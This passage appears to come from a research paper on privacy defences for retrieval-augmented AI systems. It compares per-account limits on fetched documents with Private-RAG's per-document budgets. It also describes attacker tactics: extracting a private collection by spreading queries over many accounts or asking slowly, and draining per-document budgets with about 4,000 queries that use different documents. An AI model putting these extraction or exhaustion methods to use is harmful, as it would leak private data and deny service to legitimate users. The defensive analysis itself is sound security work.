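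The operator could limit how many distinct documents each account fetches instead of how many questions it asks. Unlike the attacker, the operator knows which passages each account has fetched. A doctor may ask hundreds of questions about the same few conditions, while a crawler keeps moving on to new material, so this limit would restrict the doctor less than a limit on questions. It would still fail against an attacker with many accounts unless the operator linked them, for example through a shared payment card or questions that continue where another account stopped.

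*Private-RAG* avoids the problem by giving each document its own budget. Every use of a document draws on that budget regardless of who asked, so an attacker gains nothing from extra accounts or slow questioning. But a hostile user can use up the budgets for everyone. Wu and colleagues' medical collection had about 200,000 documents, and a question could use 50 of them. If each document can serve only one question, 4,000 questions that use different documents would leave nothing for anyone else. An operator could slow this down with a limit per account, or use a rewritten collection like Mori and colleagues', which no number of questions can exhaust.
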